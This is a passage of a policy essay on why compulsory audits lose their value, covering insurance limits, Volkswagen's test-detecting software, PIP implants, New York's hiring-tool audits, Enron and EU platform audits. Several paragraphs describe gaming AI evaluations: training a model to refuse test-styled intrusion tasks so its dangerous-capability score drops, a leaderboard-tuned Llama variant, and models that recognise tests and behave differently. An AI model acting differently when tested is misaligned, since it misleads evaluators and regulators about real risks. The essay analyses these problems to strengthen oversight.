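Insurers look like the best candidates in theory, since they can charge a riskier client more. Suppose an insurer offers the fictional developer a policy that pays up to $200 million for break-ins. After reading the auditor's report, the insurer estimates the yearly chance of a full claim at 2% without the extra safeguards and 0.5% with them. Its expected payout falls from $4 million to $1 million, so it could offer a discount of about $3 million a year if the developer turns the safeguards on. The developer would probably accept if the safeguards cost it $1 million in lost sales, but not if they cost $20 million.

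The incentive also stops at the policy limit. If a break-in could do $5 billion of damage and the limit were $200 million, the insurer would base its price on the $200 million. The other $4.8 billion would fall on the developer, or on the victims if the developer couldn't pay. In a share filing of 10 November, cited in the nonprofits' complaint, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than the entire insurance industry could underwrite. Companies list risks broadly in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this is weak evidence about what insurers will do. But if the warning is right, insurance could make developers more careful about ordinary break-ins while doing little about the catastrophes that the new laws are mainly meant to prevent.

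## How compulsory evaluations lose their value

When a score can lead to a fine, a lawsuit or a bigger insurance bill, a developer has good reason to want a better one. The developer can improve its score by making the model safer, but there are usually cheaper ways. Carmakers, medical device makers, employers and accountants have all worked under compulsory tests or audits that kept producing passes after the results had stopped being very informative. Some of the same problems have appeared in AI.

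### Cars that recognised the test

Until 2017, laboratories tested new car models in the EU on a cycle of about 20 minutes that always used the same speeds in the same order. Carmakers knew the cycle and designed for it, and much of this was legal. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, calculated that new cars emitted about 9% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the official test in 2001, and 42% more in 2015.

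Volkswagen broke the law by selling diesel cars with software that detected the American emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the pollution controls at full strength only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess in 2014 by driving two Volkswagens on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. The company confessed to American regulators in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

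AI developers face similar pressure, but they want low scores on tests of dangerous abilities. Suppose the fictional developer's model can solve 31 of the 100 network-intrusion tasks, and the developer trains it to refuse requests written in the style of those tasks. The score drops to 14, but an intruder who describes the same job in different words still gets help with all 31. Engineers would gradually produce the same result without intending to if they used the tasks to check whether refusal training is working.

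In 2025 Meta did something similar to get a high score. It entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that was tuned for conversation on a public leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two answers, and that version ranked second. The version Meta had released ranked 32nd. Models that recognise a test and change their behaviour can create the same gap between test results and ordinary use without a special version.

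Evaluators can hide their test questions from the developer. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot by AVERI, the institute that promotes frontier auditing, in which, according to three Google DeepMind employees, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The employees expect this to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies. Google would still know the subject of the test. Hiding the prompts also wouldn't show whether the tested model differed from the public version, so evaluators would need to repeat part of the test on that version.

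The EU responded to the carmakers by requiring new car models to pass a test on real roads from September 2017. Because road measurements vary more than laboratory ones, the EU at first let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. More realistic AI tests would probably give noisier scores too, and developers would ask for a similar allowance.

### Eight announced visits

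A French company, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone that no regulator had approved. Hundreds of thousands of women received its implants. The German testing company TÜV Rheinland was PIP's notified body and had certified PIP's quality system. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, announced every visit, and never inspected the business records or ordered tests of the implants.

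PIP's founder told police that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from the inspectors. A German patient who sued TÜV Rheinland argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. The court held that EU rules did not generally require a notified body to make unannounced visits, examine business records or test devices, although it had to act on any evidence of a problem. French regulators uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

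Michael Power described this weakness in *The Audit Society* (1997). Checking every product costs too much, so auditors check the organisation's system for controlling its products, and organisations learn to build systems that auditors like. Power thought an organisation might then keep its audit paperwork separate from its real work, which he called decoupling, or let the audit reshape the work, so that staff concentrate on whatever leaves a record. He argued mainly from British institutions and did not measure how often either happens. PIP was an extreme case of decoupling, because its documents listed the approved gel while its factory used another.

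Management-system certificates for AI companies carry this risk, as does the White House Accord, whose auditors check whether a company's controls operate as the company intended. Hiring software is a cruder example. New York City requires employers to commission yearly bias audits of some hiring tools, and auditors may use artificial "test data" when too little real data exists. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found that 16% of the published reports used test data. In some, the applicants' scores came from a random-number function in Python. Random scores differ little between groups, so such an audit would find little bias in any tool, however unfair.

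Since the PIP breast implant scandal, the EU has required notified bodies to make unannounced visits to makers of higher-risk devices at least once every five years and to test samples. This system is better but needs more inspectors. The requirement is in the 2017 regulation whose deadlines lawmakers later postponed because there were too few notified bodies.

An AI auditor could likewise choose 20 of the intrusion tasks without notice and rerun them. This is easy for the public model, but for a model that the developer uses only internally, the auditor has to arrange access, which gives the developer notice. Miles Brundage, AVERI's director, wants to shift attention from individual models to the companies that build them (Rozenshtein and Brundage 2026, *Scaling Laws* podcast). A company-wide audit can find unreported test runs that a model test would miss, but PIP shows the danger of dropping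 the product test. The definition of frontier auditing from Brundage and colleagues sensibly includes both.

### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants must have an independent auditor check it every year, and must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

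The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could therefore buy the same software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, reports that lawmakers narrowed the scope late in drafting, and quotes the journalism professor Hilke Schellmann calling the law "absolutely toothless".

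For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Some of the other employers may not have used such tools, some may have decided that theirs fell outside the rules, and some may have published a report where the students couldn't find it, so a missing report doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The study uses the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can't tell how many employers are breaking the law.

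Publishing an audit can also be riskier than withholding it. These audits center on the impact ratio. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, but a rejected applicant could use a low ratio in court. According to the study, the maximum fine for hiding an audit is $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

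The published ratios are also uncertain, because many applicants don't state their race or sex. Suppose 20 more people applied in the example and nobody knows their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate was 40 of 120 and the ratio was 0.67. If the tool selected them, the rate was 60 of 120 and the ratio was 1. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the audits that disclosed their missing data and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, since the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

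| Who looked | At what | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| *Null Compliance* | 391 employers, autumn 2023 | 18 audit reports; 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8 |
| Gerchick and colleagues | 116 audits in 44 reports, to November 2024 | 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8; 83% lacked race or sex data for some applicants |
| The city's enforcement agency | Published audits of 32 companies | 1 problem |
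| The state comptroller | The same 32 companies | At least 17 potential problems |

The first two rows are compatible, because one audit contains many ratios and a few low ones can be spread over many audits.

The last two rows come from an audit of the city's enforcement that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The audit concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls about hiring tools never reached the right agency. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the operator told one test caller to complain to the employer. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells the audits that the law requires and so benefits from stricter enforcement.

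The agency answered that it lacked resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to look for violators beyond those reported in complaints. The law firm WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (November 2026) reported that the agency had a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and a bigger budget, and advised companies to list their hiring tools.

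Coverage is clearer under laws on frontier AI, since computing power and revenue are easier to verify than the weight a manager gives to a score. But a covered developer still has a lot of discretion, because it writes the framework that an auditor will apply. OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project depended on what one phrase in such a framework meant.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send their audits to the enforcement agency, which would publish them all in one place and keep the old ones. An agency could also require every large employer that uses hiring software but considers itself exempt to file a signed statement saying so. Employers that would otherwise stay silent would then be making a claim that could be false. However, the agency would have to read thousands of these statements, and New York's agency had trouble with 32 audits. Bills in the state legislature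 would let applicants sue employers and the companies that make and sell the tools, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. Lawsuits would catch more violations, but they would also make an unfavourable audit even riskier to publish.

### The reviewer Enron didn't like

Arthur Andersen's conflict of interest over Enron was public before Enron failed. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, and anyone could look up the figures because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had just made companies disclose them. The SEC had wanted to ban much of this consulting, but the accounting firms and their allies in Congress resisted, so it settled mostly for disclosure.

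Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained, and in early 2001 Andersen took him off its work for the company. Enron filed for bankruptcy that December. Andersen had staff who could see the problem, but it let Enron influence which of them did the checking.

AI developers have a similar influence over their assessors. OpenAI selected all four of its embedded groups, and Anthropic wants to approve reports from firms it hasn't worked with. The Gujarat trial suggests that random assignment and payment from a pool would help a lot. A rule from American securities law might be easier to introduce. When a listed company changes its auditor, it must disclose any recent disagreements with the old auditor, and the old auditor must state in a letter whether it agrees with the company's account. Under such a rule, a developer that replaced an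 evaluator after a score of 31 would have to disclose why they had disagreed. But an auditor that gives in to its client has no disagreement to disclose, so this rule would not have exposed what Andersen did with Bass.

Industry can also influence the rules. Lobbying shaped New York's narrow definition of a hiring tool, according to research that Gerchick and colleagues cite. In AI, the fear is that leading companies will welcome duties that their smaller rivals can't afford. Vice President Vance said in September that he was uneasy that frontier companies were asking for the rules, according to the opinion newsletter Amuse on X. The newsletter expects that a shortage of assessors will do "the work a ban would have done". It says a company with $5 billion in revenue can keep an assessor on retainer, but a laboratory of 12 engineers can't.

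The example doesn't fit the FRONTIER Act very well, because only companies above $5 billion in revenue would have needed a licensed assessor. The bill would also have required the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to study the assessor market every year for barriers to entry. The argument is stronger against the November proposals in California, which would apply to all AI companies.

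Amuse on X suggests publishing waiting times, requiring written reasons for rejections, and letting developers take valid evidence from one assessor to another. Letting developers transfer evidence would make it easier to leave an assessor, but also easier to shop around for a lenient one. Developers should therefore have to give the new assessor the whole file, including unfavorable findings.

### What gets counted

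Local Law 144 requires impact ratios by race and sex, using categories that employers already report to the federal government. These figures are easy to request and calculate. The law doesn't require ratios for age, disability or pregnancy, although employers discriminate on those grounds too. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because small numbers give unreliable ratios. In the audits that *Null Compliance* examined, this removed 20% of the ratios, mostly those for Indigenous groups. The rule is statistically sensible, but it leaves some of the people most exposed to discrimination out of the results.

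A tool can therefore do well in its audit and still reject nearly every applicant with a speech impediment. An employer with a limited budget will spend it on the ratios it has to publish.

Frontier AI laws may repeat this on a larger scale. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers only harm from a single incident. Suppose an agency uses a model to allocate housing aid, and the model wrongly turns away 10,000 families over two years. An auditor working to that definition wouldn't have to examine those decisions, because the harm didn't come from a single incident. The Center for Democracy & Technology warned about this civil rights gap.

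Lawmakers have reasons besides convenience for starting with catastrophes. An engineered pathogen could do more harm than any hiring tool, and nobody could undo the harm. Other laws also cover discrimination. Since January 2026, it has been a civil rights violation in Illinois for employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, whatever their intent (National Law Review, *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026). Unlike Local Law 144, that rule forbids the discriminatory outcome itself, but enforcing it still depends on someone noticing the discrimination.

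Compulsory audits will probably crowd out other evaluations by taking up specialists' time. Only a few hundred people can do this work, and if the law makes five companies commission catastrophic-risk audits, those companies will hire most of them. Audit reports could at least list the harms that nobody examined. The list would be easy to produce, but readers may skip it, and a developer that publishes one has met its duty without testing anything more. A law could instead cover every serious harm at once, as the EU has tried with online platforms.

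### Auditing platforms before the methods were ready

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. Their providers must assess and reduce the risks these services pose to fundamental rights, elections, children and mental health, and pay for an independent audit of their compliance each year.

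The first platforms became subject to these duties in late August 2023. The European Commission adopted its rules for auditing them in October, and those rules took effect in February 2024, about halfway through the first year under audit. The rules covered how to structure the work and report conclusions, but they didn't define good compliance for most duties. Auditors had to work that out from the Act's broad wording and the platforms' interpretations of it.

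The first reports came out in late 2024. For each duty, the auditor gave a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Large accounting firms did many of the audits, but the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, hired Holistic AI, one of the two busiest auditors under New York's hiring law. Each firm had to set many of its own criteria, so a "positive" may not mean the same thing for different platforms.

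Some of the duties suited an audit well, such as providing a working complaints form or a searchable archive of adverts. Judging whether a platform has correctly assessed its effect on teenagers' mental health is much harder, since researchers disagree about how to measure that. An auditor can confirm that the assessment exists, covers every risk on the list and went to senior managers, but a poor assessment could meet all of those conditions. The fictional developer's auditor has the same difficulty with the 20% limit, although the limit at least gives the auditor a number to check against.

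The Commission had opened formal proceedings against X, TikTok and Meta by the end of April 2024, months before the first audit reports appeared, so it did not rely on these audits to find problems. The audits still have some value, because platforms must be audited every year and one that gets a negative conclusion has a month to set out its response. If the Commission compares the reports and publishes the criteria it prefers, later audits should be easier to compare.

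### How accountants and boiler inspectors improved

People who favour starting early can point out that financial auditing was also bad when it became compulsory. Federal laws of 1933 and 1934 led to compulsory audits for American listed companies. In 1938 it emerged that McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, had invented about $19 million of its $87 million in assets, including stock in warehouses that didn't exist. Its auditor, Price Waterhouse, had checked the paperwork without visiting the warehouses, which was normal practice. The SEC held public hearings, and in 1939 the accountants' professional body told its members to observe stocktaking and confirm debts with the customers who supposedly owed them, as auditors still do.

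Boiler rules developed in a similar way in the United States. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. In 1907 the state set up a board to write boiler rules, and other states wrote their own, which often conflicted. When the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a common code in 1915, it could draw on years of experience among inspectors and manufacturers. If Massachusetts had waited for the common code, it would have gone without rules for eight more years.

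Supporters of compulsory AI audits expect the same kind of learning. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the FRONTIER Act would turn independent verification into a separate field, drawing engineers and evaluators from the companies that now have most of the expertise. It also argues that insurers can't price catastrophic AI risk until they can rely on a third party's assessment.

In both older cases, failures were hard to hide because investors eventually lost money and boilers blew up. A public body then investigated how the checking was done as well as the company, and could make every auditor or manufacturer change its methods. The new methods also involved examining the thing itself, such as the stock in the warehouse. Manheim and colleagues add that American drug regulators publish the results of their factory inspections, so outsiders can see whether a company's problems keep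 coming back.

New York's hiring law had almost none of this for its first two years. An applicant whom a biased tool rejects usually sees only a rejection email, so there was no visible failure to investigate. The law also didn't assign anyone to review the auditors. The state comptroller eventually did part of that job by rechecking the same 32 companies.

Learning from failures is also slow, and the failures do a lot of damage. Enron collapsed more than 60 years after McKesson & Robbins, and financial auditors had missed many frauds in between. That is a tolerable way to improve the auditing of hiring tools or company accounts, but a poor one for models that might help someone make a pathogen. AI has some visible failures to learn from, such as the attack on Hugging Face, but a wrong score has no visible effect by itself. If the fictional developer's model can solve 31 tasks and the auditor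 accepts a score of 14, the mistake will stay hidden until an intruder uses the model, unless a regulator pays a second team to rerun some of the tasks.
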